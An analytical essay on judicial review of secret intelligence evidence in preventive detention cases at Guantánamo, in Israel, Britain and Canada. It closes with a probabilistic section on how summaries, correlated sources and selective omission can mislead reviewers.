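The panel and the court reached different results even though neither received the reporting behind the documents. Parhat had lawyers in the appeals court, and they supplied evidence about the likely Chinese source and the contradictory testimony about the camp. The judges issued their opinion 11 weeks after hearing argument, while the panel had decided on the day of its hearing. The panel had noticed that the source documents were missing but confirmed the detention anyway, whereas the judges treated their absence as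 a failure of proof.

### Habeas hearings begin

Eight days before the decision in Parhat's case, the Supreme Court ruled in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) that Guantánamo detainees had a constitutional right to habeas review, which Congress had tried to take away. The Court also held that the appeals court's review of tribunal decisions was not an adequate substitute. A habeas judge had to be able to assess the government's evidence, consider exculpatory evidence and order a detainee's release. Detainees could also present evidence discovered after their tribunals, which the appeals court's review had not allowed.

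Trial judges in Washington began to hear the cases. A November 2008 order required the government to file its evidence and disclose exculpatory evidence. In the case of Mohammed Al-Adahi, a Yemeni, the government also handed over two categories of discovery material (information that one side must give the other), according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Al-Adahi v. Obama* (2009). Lawyers with security clearances could contest classified evidence that their clients could not see. Hearsay remained admissible, but judges were supposed to give it only as much weight as its reliability justified.

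These judges had more evidence, more argument and more power than the tribunals, but they still often worked from an official's summary of an interrogation without seeing the notes it was based on. Over the next three years, the D.C. Circuit heard appeals from their decisions and changed how they had to treat such evidence.

### Weighing the evidence as a whole

Intelligence officials often describe their work as assembling a mosaic, in which many small pieces form a picture that no piece shows alone. Brookings' *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* (2016) says some trial judges reacted strongly against the idea that the government could prove its case this way. When the appeals court reversed Al-Adahi's victory in July 2010, it said these judges had erred.

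Quimbee's *Mohammed Al-Adahi v. Barack Obama*, a summary for law students, gives the main facts. Al-Adahi went to Afghanistan in 2001 and lived with his brother-in-law, a close associate of Osama bin Laden. He met bin Laden twice, stayed in a guesthouse used by al-Qaida recruits, and attended a camp where many of the September 11 attackers had trained. He denied being part of al-Qaida. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, ordered his release after finding, among other things, that attending the camp was "not sufficient" to prove membership.

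According to the appeals court, Kessler had required each item of evidence to prove the case on its own. The judges attributed this to a failure to understand conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. *Disconnecting the Dots*, a Washington Examiner commentary that welcomed the decision, explains that the court contrasted coin flips, which do not affect each other, with events that make other events more or less likely.

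The court's point is sound, as a simple example shows. Suppose that 20% of travellers to a certain region joined al-Qaida, and that each of three facts is three times as likely to be true of a man who joined as of a man who did not. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, one raises the probability that he joined from 20% to 43%, two raise it to 69%, and all three raise it to 87%. A judge who asks whether each fact is sufficient by itself will find that none is, and will release a man who very probably joined.

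But the calculation assumes that the facts are true and that each adds something new. The first assumption caused little trouble in Al-Adahi's case, because he admitted much of his history and disputed what it meant. It is harder to justify when the facts come from doubtful reports. The second assumption fails if one mistaken informant supplied all three facts, which should then count roughly as one. A judge has to examine the source of each item before combining them. Judges can still do this when they weigh the evidence together, although a judge who fears reversal may spend less time on it.

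The appeals court also doubted that the Constitution required the government to meet the preponderance standard, but it assumed that the standard applied without deciding the question. SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Supreme Court, reported that the judges cited precedents in which the lower standard of "probable cause" had been enough.

### Accurately recorded or true?

The next major dispute was over a single interrogation report. Pakistani forces had seized Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, near the Afghan border in late 2001. According to the report, he told an interviewer that a man called Ibrahim had recruited him for jihad, and that the Taliban had trained him and sent him to the front line. Latif later denied it all, saying he had travelled to find treatment for a head injury from a 1994 car accident, and that officials had misunderstood him or attributed someone else's words to him.

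The trial judge ordered Latif's release. The government had redacted much of the report, and nobody else had reported seeing Latif at a training camp or in battle. The report also appeared to contain mistakes. It said he had gone to Jordan with a friend for treatment of a hand injury, but medical records showed that Latif himself had gone there with a head injury. He also had a plausible explanation for his journey and documents that supported his medical history.

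In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit overturned this decision by two votes to one. Judge Janice Rogers Brown held that courts must apply a "presumption of regularity" to official government records, including intelligence reports. Courts must presume that the official identified the speaker correctly and summarized his words accurately, unless the detainee rebuts the presumption, but they need not presume that the speaker told the truth.

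| Question about an interrogation report | Does the court presume the answer under *Latif*? |
|---|---|
| Does it accurately record who spoke and what he said? | Yes, unless the detainee rebuts it |
| Was the speaker telling the truth? | No |
| Do the facts make the detention lawful? | No |

Trial judges had been willing to presume such documents authentic, but not accurate. Brookings distinguishes two meanings of a presumption of accuracy. It notes that Brown appeared to adopt the one that covers only whether information was recorded correctly, while the dissent feared that the presumption would go further in practice.

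The presumption makes sense in ordinary cases. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025) explains that it stops small errors from derailing a court's review or paralyzing the executive branch. Brown added that interrogators had written the report to prevent attacks, not for use in court, and so had every reason to be accurate. Latif later confirmed many of its details, including his home town, his mother's name and his route to Afghanistan. The report also named an Afghan commander called Abu Fazl, and Latif later spoke of an imam with a similar name, Abdul Fadel. Brown thought a few mishearings could hardly have turned an innocent story into one with weapons training and a posting at the front. She also distinguished the case from Parhat's, because this report had a known source, Latif himself.

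Judge David Tatel, dissenting, argued that courts presume tax receipts and court records are accurate because they have good reason to trust how officials produce them, but interrogators had produced this report "by a clandestine method that we know almost nothing about". An interpreter, a note-taker and a report writer could each have introduced mistakes, and might have filled gaps with what they expected to hear. Brown replied that someone inventing a Taliban fighter would not have added that he "never fired a shot".

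Tatel also listed errors that trial judges had found in other cases. A typing error in an interrogation report had led the government to maintain for more than three years that a detainee named Al Mutairi had manned an anti-aircraft weapon. Three reports in another case contained wrong dates because interrogators or interpreters had confused the Islamic and Western calendars. The judge who ordered Latif's release had written elsewhere that inaccuracies in such summaries were "usually impossible to detect". These examples show that courts could find some of the errors when they looked, but not how common the errors were.

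The distinction between accurate recording and truth is correct, and it matters when an informant accuses someone else, because a judge can accept that the informant made the accusation and still conclude that he lied. The distinction did little to help Latif, because the report described his own supposed confession. He did not claim that anyone had coerced it, and all the judges agreed that his detention was lawful if the report was accurate. The only dispute was therefore over the report's accuracy, which the presumption covered.

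It also brought back the problem Garland had identified in Parhat's case. The best evidence of whether the report matched Latif's words was the interview notes, and the government did not produce them at trial. It later said it had found the notes and that they confirmed the report, and Latif's lawyers received them in some form. Brown sent the case back so that the trial judge could assess Latif's credibility and consider new evidence. Judge Karen Henderson agreed with Brown's analysis but thought sending the case back was pointless, because she believed the record already showed that Latif was part of al Qaida or the Taliban.

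Brown may have been right about what Latif said. The matching names are hard to explain otherwise, and Tatel called her reading plausible. But comparing the report with the notes is a better way to find out than presuming that they agree. After the court released a less redacted version of the opinions, Lawfare, a website on national security law, concluded that Tatel still had the stronger argument.

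### How the results changed

*No Hearing Habeas* (Denbeaux, Hafetz and colleagues, 2012), another Seton Hall study, compared trial judges' decisions before and after the appeals court reversed Al-Adahi's victory. It covered the published decisions for 46 detainees and left out the Uighurs because the government had conceded their cases. It recorded how judges treated four common allegations: that a detainee had committed a hostile act, stayed in a suspect guesthouse, attended a training camp or travelled by a suspect route.

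| | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 34 | 12 |
| Detainee won | 20 (59%) | 1 (8%) |
| Allegations studied | 85 | 29 |
| Judge accepted | 41 (48%) | 17 (59%) |
| Judge rejected | 34 (40%) | 4 (14%) |
| Judge gave no clear answer | 10 (12%) | 8 (28%) |

Only Latif won later, and the appeals court overturned his win. It also overturned five of the 20 earlier wins, including Al-Adahi's, but it sent two of those five cases back for more work without ruling on whether the detention was lawful.

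The change is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 21 wins had been spread at random over the 46 decisions, the last 12 would have included at most one win about once in 400 times. That figure assumes the decisions were independent, which they were not. For example, judges decided six of the early cases on a single day, and detainees won five of them. Without those six, detainees still won 15 of the remaining 28 early cases.

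The case list shows that detainees won 15 of 24 decisions in 2008 and 2009, five of ten in 2010 before the reversal, and one of 12 afterwards. The sharpest fall came just when the appeals court changed the method, so a gradual decline does not explain much of the drop either. The court's revision of the law was probably the main cause. But the study's claim that the pattern "could only be due to" that revision is too strong, because 12 cases is a small sample and the later ones may have involved stronger evidence.

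The fall in rejected allegations is also slightly less steep than it first appears, because judges more often left allegations unresolved. For hostile acts, they accepted the allegation in 44% of cases before the reversal and 43% afterwards, but the share of cases without a clear answer rose from 6% to 43%. Among resolved allegations of all kinds, judges rejected 45% before the reversal and 19% afterwards. A judge who weighs everything together may not need to decide every allegation, so leaving one unresolved doesn't prove that the judge read the evidence carelessly.

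Denbeaux and colleagues describe the later decisions as judicial deference to the government. The figures fit that description but don't show which group of decisions was more accurate. Some detainees who won early may have belonged to al Qaida or the Taliban if Kessler's method was wrong, and some who lost later were wrongly detained if the appeals court gave weak reports too much credit. No independent record shows which decisions were correct, so no one can calculate a catch rate or a false override rate. The study suggests that the rules for weighing evidence can matter as much as access to it, because the results changed after July 2010 even though access did not shrink then.

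### Were the courts better than the tribunals?

The tribunals ruled for about 7% of detainees, while trial judges ruled for 59% before the reversal. This gap does not measure how many mistakes the tribunals made, because the judges worked under different conditions. They had time, lawyers with security clearances for the detainee, and disclosure of exculpatory evidence, and they did not have to presume that the government's reports were accurate. The legal question could also differ. The judge in Latif's case asked whether he was part of al Qaida or the Taliban, but a tribunal could also confirm the detention of a man who had only supported them.

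The detainees also differed. The tribunals decided 572 cases, but only 240 prisoners remained when a government review began in January 2009. Releases and the government's concession to the Uighurs probably removed some of the weakest cases against detainees, which should have left cases that were harder for detainees to win. But detainees' lawyers may have pushed their strongest cases forward first. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the gap came from any one of them.

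That government review offers another comparison. On taking office, President Barack Obama ordered officials to reconsider every remaining prisoner. The Guantanamo Review Task Force reported in January 2010 that six departments and agencies, including the Defense and Justice Departments and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had agreed unanimously on what to do with each of the 240. In the memorandum enclosing the report, the Department of Justice gave the totals:

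| Decision | Detainees |
|---|---|
| Transfer to another country, with security measures | 126 |
| Active prosecution or investigation | 36 |
| Continued detention without trial | 48 |
| Conditional detention of Yemenis because of conditions in Yemen | 30 |

Officials had originally referred 44 detainees for prosecution, of whom 36 still had active cases or investigations.

The officials conducting the review had to decide what to do with each prisoner next, while the judges had to decide whether the law allowed the government to hold him. The share of prisoners the review approved for transfer, just over half, therefore measures something different from the detainees' early success rate in court, though the two figures look close. The review's report states that for many of the men approved for transfer there was "reliable evidence" of conduct that gave a legal basis for detention. emptywheel's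 *Task Force Conclusion Many Detainees Were Legally Detained* (2010) objects that this leaves unclear how many of the rest of those men had no such evidence against them.

News coverage of the report emphasized very different findings. JURIST's *Most Guantanamo detainees 'low-level' combatants* (2010) emphasized that only about two dozen of the 240 detainees were leaders, operatives or facilitators involved in plots against the United States. The Weekly Standard's *Inside the Gitmo Task Force's Final Report* (2010) emphasized that 95% had at least some noteworthy connection to the terrorist network. Both findings can be true, and neither measures how many people were wrongly detained. The Weekly Standard also notes that 59 of the 126 men approved for transfer had been approved before, so the Task Force was confirming earlier decisions to let them go while they were still at Guantánamo.

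## Is it enough for a judge or a cleared lawyer to see the secret evidence?

In the American habeas cases, detainees' own lawyers could obtain security clearances and contest evidence that their clients never saw. In Israel, the judge examines secret evidence in a closed hearing, without the detainee or the detainee's lawyer, and has a duty to test it on the detainee's behalf. Britain and Canada give much of that task to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who contests secret evidence for a person who may not see it. The judge and the special advocate are both outside the security services, but only the advocate has the job of arguing that the evidence is wrong.

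### The judge as defence lawyer

Administrative detention allows Israel to hold people without charge to prevent future attacks. Most of these detainees are Palestinians whom the army holds under military orders. A military court reviews each order, and the detainee can appeal to a military appeals court and then petition the Supreme Court.

In *Agbar v. IDF Commander in Judaea and Samaria* (2007), Israeli Supreme Court Justice Elyakim Rubinstein wrote that a detainee who cannot see most of the evidence or cross-examine anyone has no proper chance to defend himself, so the court should appoint itself "temporary defence counsel". He quoted an earlier ruling that information from one source cannot be compared to information from several, and that a claim based on informers alone is weaker than the same claim backed by documents. But he acknowledged a limit, quoting the Talmud: "a judge only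 has what his eyes see". The panel read the secret material, questioned officials about it and upheld both detentions, including that of a high-school student.

*Lifting the Veil of Secrecy* (Krebs, 2012) examined all 322 administrative detention cases that Israel's Supreme Court decided from 2000 to 2010 and found none in which the court ordered a detainee's release or openly rejected the secret evidence. Of the 220 cases that reached a hearing, 95% relied on secret evidence that the state presented in a closed session. Shiri Krebs had worked as a legal adviser to the court's president for part of that period. Before her study, legal scholars had praised this kind of review as robust, largely because of a few well-known rulings.

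Krebs left one famous case out of her count. In 2000 the court ruled that the government could not hold Lebanese men who posed no danger themselves as "bargaining chips" for future negotiations, and some of them went free. The judges only had to decide what the law allowed, so the case is weak evidence of how well they could check intelligence on an individual.

Most of the cases, 282 of the 322, concerned military orders:

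| Result | Petitions |
|---|---|
| Detainee withdrew before the hearing | 102 (36%) |
| Detainee withdrew after the hearing | 53 (19%) |
| Court dismissed the petition | 125 (44%) |
| Court granted the petition, at least in part | 2 (less than 1%) |

Neither of the two successful petitions freed anyone. In one, the court struck down rules that let the army hold people for 12 or 18 days before they saw a judge, but it gave the state six months to replace the rules. The state filed the other petition. *The Secret Keepers*, a later book chapter by Krebs, recounts that the military appeals court had twice found that the secret evidence did not justify holding Farhat Mahmad, whom the state accused of belonging to Hamas. The Supreme Court read the evidence differently, called the decision to release him "extremely unreasonable" and reversed it.

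Mahmad's case also shows how the system may have caught mistakes even though the Supreme Court ordered no releases. Two lower courts had already considered each military order, and they may have ended some mistaken detentions. Nobody knows how many of the people who reached the Supreme Court should have been free. This is even harder to determine than at Guantánamo, because it depends on what a person would do in future. Krebs points out that everyone learns of the mistake when a judge frees someone who then carries out an attack, but nobody can find out when a judge detains someone who would have done nothing.

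### Why the judges seldom disagreed

To understand the results, Krebs interviewed 17 people who had taken part in such cases: five retired Supreme Court justices, four state attorneys, four defence lawyers, two representatives of the Israeli Security Agency and two former detainees. The sample is small, and she found some interviewees through others. But people on opposite sides described the same weaknesses, which makes their accounts more credible than complaints from the losing side alone.

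One retired justice said, "The judges cannot differ with the ISA story" (the ISA is the security agency). No defence lawyer was there to say that an event had never happened. The justice could think independently but lacked the tools to do more. In most cases the decision depended on a closed session of about 20 minutes. A state attorney admitted that "in some cases even I felt that it was too easy".

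A defence lawyer recalled that the agency took two years to tell one of his clients that its suspicions involved a murder near his home. The client said he had nothing to do with it. When the lawyer raised this in court, the justices looked surprised and seemed to know nothing about it. The state issued two more detention orders before the client went free. This is one lawyer's recollection and doesn't prove that his client was innocent, but a judge who reads a file alone can't ask the suspect, the only person who might be able to explain it.

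Disagreement was even harder because the same officials and state attorneys came back to the closed sessions in case after case. One attorney said that the sessions "create intimacy" between the state's representatives and the justices, and an agency legal adviser remarked that "we all know each other and work together". Familiarity can help a judge learn which officials are careful, but only if the judge later finds out which of their claims were wrong. This seldom happens in preventive detention, so trust can grow whether or not the officials deserve it.

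The growing number of cases also affected the quality of the evidence. Israel held 12 Palestinians in administrative detention in December 2000, shortly after an uprising began, and more than 900 by the end of 2002. The agency adviser told Krebs that before the uprising his colleagues had collected information about a small number of people "with tweezers", but that the quality fell when they had to do so for hundreds. A state attorney called the process, from the first order to the last petition, "a copy-paste from the beginning to the end".

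The court's decisions were often brief too. Of the 127 petitions about military orders that ended in a judgment, 89 received one to six lines. In the 40 cases under two other detention laws, which cover Israelis and certain foreigners, most judgments ran to more than three pages. Two-thirds of the court's decisions on military orders did not mention how long the person had been detained. A short judgment can follow careful thought, but it gives others little of the court's reasoning to check.

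The judges criticized how the state treated detainees, but this rarely changed the result. In a 2013 case, the lawyer for Jaber Mamduch Aberah asked a military prosecutor what his client had supposedly done and when. The prosecutor refused to answer and said the judges would hear everything in the closed session. The Supreme Court decided that the answers would not have endangered security and disclosed most of them. It then upheld the detention without giving Aberah's lawyer a chance to use what he had learned. The judges may have been right about Aberah, but they concluded, without hearing his reply, that it would make no difference.

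### Cases that end before a judgment

The number of petitions kept rising even though the court released nobody. According to the lawyers and officials whom Krebs interviewed, this was because a petition led the security agency to reassess whether it still needed to hold the person. If the agency still wanted the detention to continue, a state attorney examined the strength of the case and sometimes pressed for a settlement, usually a promise to end the detention within a couple of months. Some of the 102 early withdrawals followed such deals. Others happened because the defence concluded that the secret evidence was strong and that a hearing might do harm. Krebs does not say how many withdrawals fell into each group.

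The judges also bargained. In 17 of the 180 military-order cases they heard, they recorded an agreement between the two sides, typically that the state would not renew the detention without new intelligence. In another 23, they made specific recommendations to the state. Rubinstein had defended the court similarly in *Agbar*, writing that the secret material was usually serious enough to justify detention, and that in the exceptional cases courtroom discussion sometimes persuaded the state to change its position.

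Review can therefore correct mistakes even if the reviewer never overrides anything. Suppose 100 detainees file petitions and 20 of them should be free. The agency looks again because of the petitions and releases 15 of those 20. If the judges then uphold the other 85 detentions, the court's override rate is zero, even though filing has corrected three-quarters of the mistakes. The judges also see a much stronger set of cases, with 5 mistakes in 85 instead of 20 in 100.

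But a court's record would look the same if the agency released only people it had already planned to release. Agency representatives told Krebs that many settlements reflected what they had intended all along. One state attorney said that meaningful review by his own office was "not more than a myth". Nobody can tell how much the petitions achieved without knowing when each withdrawn case would have ended anyway.

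The bargaining can also hurt detainees, who negotiate without knowing how good the evidence against them is and so may accept a poor offer. A defence lawyer argued that if the agency is willing to free someone after one more detention order, its case is weak and it should free him at once. The agency's own representatives said it tends to settle when it thinks its evidence is too thin and the judges might intervene. The weakest cases are therefore settled before any judge can examine them. Judges see mostly the agency's better work, which may strengthen their trust in the rest.

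A more extreme version appeared during the Gaza war. Verfassungsblog's *Habeas Corpus and the Strategy of "Catch Us If You Can"* (2026), a highly critical opinion piece by Or Bassok, reports that Ameeneh Qumber, a lawyer at the Israeli human rights organisation HaMoked, had filed more than 60 habeas petitions for people the army had detained in Gaza and had never met any of them. Each time, the army released the detainee before the hearing, and the court closed the case because there was nothing left to decide. One of Bassok's examples is Hilal al-Bashiti, a 16-year-old whom soldiers had taken from a food line in June 2025.

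For these detainees, the petition may have worked as well as winning in court. Some might have been released at the same time anyway, but more than 60 releases before a hearing are hard to explain by chance. However, the court never decided whether the army had grounds to hold any of them, so there was no ruling that might have helped other detainees. The army detained thousands of people in Gaza, most of whom had nobody to file a petition for them.

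### How much the person must know

In Britain, the main rulings on secret evidence concern what the affected person must learn. In February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights decided *A v United Kingdom*, a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after September 11, 2001. The detainees had special advocates, but the judges held that a special advocate could do little for a detainee who did not know enough to give useful instructions. Each detainee had to receive the gist, the minimum account of the case against them that would let them answer it.

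The court applied this test to each man separately. The government had given some of them specific allegations they could try to rebut, such as meetings with named suspects at particular times and places. It had told two others that they had raised money for terrorism, but withheld the evidence that connected the money to terrorism. These two could explain where the money came from but could not contest that connection, and the court found that their hearings had been unfair.

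Four months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, extended the rule to control orders. These orders could be imposed without a criminal conviction, and they restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet. The judges held unanimously that a control order hearing could not be fair if the suspect did not know the essence of the case against them, however convincing the secret evidence looked.

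In a passage that Krebs quotes, Lord Phillips explained that in many cases a judge cannot be sure that telling the suspect more would leave the result unchanged, because facts that look suspicious may have an innocent explanation that only the suspect can give. He cited another judge, Lord Justice Sedley, who recalled that lawyers had often seen apparently cast-iron evidence "reduced to wreckage by ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination". Krebs contrasts this with the Israeli court's confidence in Aberah's case. The contrast holds, although she slightly overstates Phillips's view by extending it from many cases to all.

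A person given the gist may learn the allegation but not who made it, as happened to Al Futuri at Guantánamo. Under the British system, the special advocate has to question the source on the person's behalf.

The rule also doesn't cover every closed hearing. The government told an official review that, as far as it knew, courts had required this level of disclosure only where the state had acted against someone, for example by freezing their assets. In other cases, judges weigh fairness against secrecy. Even where a court orders disclosure, the government may drop that part of its case to keep the information secret.

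### A lawyer who cannot speak freely to the client

British special advocates can talk to the person they represent until they see the secret evidence, but after that they need permission. If the file places a man in a certain town on a certain day, his special advocate cannot simply ask him where he was, because the question could reveal what the government knows. The advocate has to guess which facts the man might dispute, or rely on what he said before either of them knew what would matter.

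Special advocates described these and other problems to Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, for the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). They objected that the ban on contact covered even purely procedural questions. They also said the government had broken promises of training and support, especially in Northern Ireland, and had never supplied a searchable database of secret judgments. Ouseley found that no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used the library of those judgments at the Royal Courts of Justice in London. He saw no proof that the lack of a database had put special advocates at a disadvantage, but he urged the government to build one.

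The government feared that messages to clients would expose secrets, and complained that special advocates used their requests to get closed material disclosed. In its response, the Ministry of Justice's *Closed Material Procedure* (2024), the government agreed to propose court rules that recognise a confidential channel to the client. The rules would also formalise an existing practice that lets government lawyers approve a message without going to a judge. Both changes save time, but the messages still have to pass a security check.

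Ouseley examined the Justice and Security Act 2013, which brought closed hearings into ordinary civil cases. The person shut out of these hearings is usually suing the government or challenging one of its decisions. Before the Act, a judge could keep sensitive material secret only by excluding it from the case, so neither side could use it. The government argued that this forced it to pay to settle claims it could have defeated. Special advocates replied that closed hearings could never be fair and were at best less unfair than the alternatives.

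Ouseley concluded that the Act was achieving its main aims and had helped both sides. His best example is a challenge to British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which the claimant won in the Court of Appeal. Without the secret material, he wrote, the claim would have failed because the court would have presumed that officials had acted properly. Adnan Latif lost in Washington because of the same kind of presumption, but here secret evidence rebutted it. Special advocates also accept that the government has sometimes lost cases that would have been hard to try without closed hearings.

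Other results are harder to interpret. Ouseley listed 52 cases in which someone had asked for closed proceedings during the Act's first five years. Courts refused very few requests, and no court later revoked its permission, although the Act requires judges to keep it under review. None of the listed damages claims went to a trial at which the government defended itself, even though making such trials possible was one of the main reasons for the Act. For instance, a group of claims over British action against Libyan citizens ended in a settlement with no admission of liability in July 2019, four years after the first request for closed proceedings.

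Special advocates took the settlements as evidence that the Act had failed. Ouseley thought it "highly likely" that the two sides had settled on a sounder basis than they could have before, because the government and the special advocate knew what evidence a judge would see. He is right that a settlement doesn't show who would have won. But the terms are confidential, so nobody can check his view that the settlements had a sounder basis.

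His argument also has a gap, which he partly recognised. Settlements tended to come after the special advocate and the government had gone through the secret evidence, but before the government had to disclose any more of it. The claimant had to decide whether to accept without knowing what the evidence contained. Claimants in London were therefore bargaining in much the same position as detainees in Israel.

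Ouseley recommended letting special advocates attend settlement talks and put the claimant's case to the government in private. The Ministry of Justice refused, arguing that the talks usually concern only open matters such as the amount of damages, that they take place in rooms unsuitable for discussing secret material, and that new rules would slow them down. The practical objections have some force, but the strength of the secret evidence affects what a claim is worth, so it is hard to see how the parties can discuss damages separately from that evidence.

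Ouseley's list cannot be used to calculate how often special advocates changed a result, because they argue in secret and judges put some of their reasons in secret judgments. The British results also cannot be compared with the Israeli ones, since most of the cases on the list concern damages, passports or other official decisions rather than detention.

### Canada changes its system

Canada has tried both designs. Under its immigration law, ministers can sign a security certificate against a foreigner they consider dangerous. The certificate can lead to detention and deportation, and a judge decides whether it is reasonable. Until 2008, the judge examined the secret evidence without a special advocate, much as in Israel.

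In *Charkaoui* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada found it unconstitutional to rely on a judge alone to test secret evidence. The court accepted that judges were conscientious and independent, but said that a judge who saw only what the ministers supplied could not make up for the lack of an opponent who knew the evidence and could challenge it. It gave Parliament a year to change the law, and Parliament introduced special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers.

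The Israeli justices Krebs interviewed had reached a similar view from experience. Four of the five supported using special advocates, and one said it would be "better than nothing". The state attorneys supported the idea too, though one expected it only to make the process "look better". Some defence lawyers opposed it for that reason. Another thought it could help only if Israel detained few people, because nobody could investigate hundreds of cases properly.

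A special advocate also can't investigate evidence that has been destroyed. Canada's intelligence service had a policy of destroying officers' original notes once they had written their reports, and it had destroyed notes of interviews with Charkaoui. In a second *Charkaoui* ruling, in 2008, the Supreme Court held that the service must keep such notes when it investigates a particular person. Otherwise the judge would have only the service's summaries and might be unable to verify them. But the court did not stop the case against Charkaoui.

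Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian, faced a certificate that rested partly on summaries of intercepted conversations, and the service had destroyed the originals. In *Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the new system but read strong protections into it. The person named in a certificate must receive a minimum account of the case, and if the government will not provide it, the government must withdraw the evidence concerned. Judges should also be generous in letting special advocates contact the people they represent.

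But the court allowed the summaries to stay in the case. It accepted that the service had breached its duty to keep the originals, but found that this had not seriously harmed Harkat's ability to answer the allegations. That is difficult to judge without the originals, which would reveal any mistake in the summaries.

The Canadian results show that a government can lose under this design. Ministers signed new certificates against five men in 2008, after the law changed. Courts upheld those against Harkat and Mohamed Mahjoub but found those against Hassan Almrei and Mahmoud Jaballah unreasonable. Charkaoui's certificate collapsed in 2009, when the government withdrew evidence instead of disclosing it. Five cases are too few to show how much of this was due to the special advocates, who were introduced at the same time as wider disclosure. The judges could also give each case far longer than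 the 20 minutes of a closed session in Jerusalem.

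## How does summarising evidence hide errors from a reviewer?

A reviewer who is not allowed to hear a recording that still exists is in much the same position as the Canadian judges in Mohamed Harkat's case, who had only summaries of recordings that no longer existed. Careful writers lose less of the evidence than careless ones, but every summary is subject to a limit from information theory, the mathematics of measuring and transmitting information.

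### A limit on every summary

Let T be the truth about an allegation, E the underlying evidence, and S a summary that someone wrote using only E. The data-processing inequality is

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; E).

I(T; S), the mutual information between the truth and the summary, measures how much reading the summary reduces uncertainty about the truth, on average. A summary made only from the evidence cannot carry more information about the truth than the evidence does, whether a person or a computer shortens, translates or reorders the material.

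A summary may be more useful than the documents behind it if the writer knows from elsewhere that an informant has lied before and adds a warning. But the writer's knowledge is then part of the underlying evidence too, and the reviewer needs to know where it came from.

The inequality applies to every later step, from an interpreter's translation to the interrogator's notes, the official report and any summary of that report. Each step can preserve or lose information about the truth, but it cannot add any unless somebody brings in new evidence. Extra reviews, such as the legal adviser's check at Guantánamo, cannot recover a missing fact if everyone reads the same record.

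### Four reports or one?

Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and then reads a summary of four reports that support an allegation. Each report is three times as likely to exist if the allegation is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the reviewer can multiply the odds by three for each, giving 81 to 1. If all four repeat one source, the reviewer should multiply by three only once, giving 3 to 1. Suppose the writer also omitted an exculpatory item that is five times as likely to exist if the allegation is false as if it is true. Counting it would lower the odds to 3 to 5.

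| Underlying evidence | Odds that the allegation is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent reports | 81 to 1 | 81/82, about 99% |
| One source, repeated four times | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One source, repeated four times, and an omitted exculpatory item | 3 to 5 | 37.5% |

The reviewer reads the same summary in all three cases, even though the right decision under a "more likely than not" standard changes from detention to release. The judges in Parhat's case suspected repetition only because several documents used identical wording, and paraphrasing the documents would have removed that clue.

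Real sources often fall somewhere between full independence and exact repetition. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in AI-assisted science, uses a standard statistical model to count them. If the errors in n reports all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the reports carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent reports. Applied roughly to the example above, that gives a probability of about 85%. At the same correlation, even a thousand reports are worth less than two independent ones.

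Correlation also makes it much more common for all the advisers to be wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If 14 advisers err independently, all 14 are wrong on about one in 20 million questions. This rises to about one in 2,000 with a correlation of 0.2 in the model's underlying variables, and about one in 67 with a correlation of 0.5. Correlation also reduces visible disagreement. At least two advisers take each side on about 95% of questions if they are independent, but on only 63% at a correlation of 0.5. A reviewer who treats disagreement as a warning sign therefore gets fewer warnings from panels that are more likely to be unanimously wrong.

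A reviewer who looks only for copied text will miss some of these connections. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015), a paper on combining databases, notes that sources can also be correlated because they extract information in similar ways. Two interrogation reports with different wording might share an interpreter, for example, or a belief about what members of a group usually do. The paper also considers sources that cover different information. If one of them doesn't mention a claim made by the other, that should hardly reduce belief in the claim. Nobody else had reported seeing Adnan Latif at a training camp, but how much this helped him depended on whether the other sources were in a position to see him there. To judge agreement or silence, a reviewer needs to know what each source could have observed.

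A reviewer can also count evidence twice by treating an official's advice as confirmation of the file the official based it on. Amin and colleagues, who describe this mistake in people advised by an AI, call it correlation neglect. In a simple version of their model, a person has a prior belief about some quantity and one piece of evidence, each with an error variance of 1. An adviser then repeats the same evidence. If the person ignores the advice, their average squared error is 1/2. If they treat it as independent, they expect an average of 1/3 but actually get 5/9, so the advice makes them more confident and less accurate.

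Amin and colleagues cite work by four sets of researchers, published between 2009 and 2023, as evidence that people neglect correlation. But people can also be wary of it. In an experiment described in *Correlation Concern* (2021), Epstein and Halevy offered bets on two events without telling people how the events were related. Most people did not act as if they had assigned probabilities to the possible relationships, and most of that group at least weakly preferred bets that did not depend on the relationship. These people knew they were missing information, whereas someone who reads a list of four reports may not think to ask whether they are connected.

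### Leaving things out

A writer can mislead a reviewer without including anything false. Suppose each item in a person's file independently has a 75% chance of looking incriminating if the person is guilty and a 25% chance if they are innocent. An incriminating item is then three times as likely under guilt, as before. Whenever a file contains at least four incriminating items, the writer puts four of them in the summary and leaves out the rest of the file. The reviewer again starts at even odds of guilt.

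| Items in the file | Chance that an innocent person's file produces this summary | Probability of guilt after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 99% |
| 10 | 22% | 82% |
| 20 | 77% | 56% |
| 40 | More than 99% | 50% |

The summary is powerful evidence if the file contains only four items, but worthless if it contains 40, because almost anyone's file of that size would produce the same summary. The reviewer therefore needs to know how many items the writer looked through and how the writer chose among them. Recorders at Guantánamo did not keep a single file of everything they had examined, so even a reviewer who asked could not have found out.

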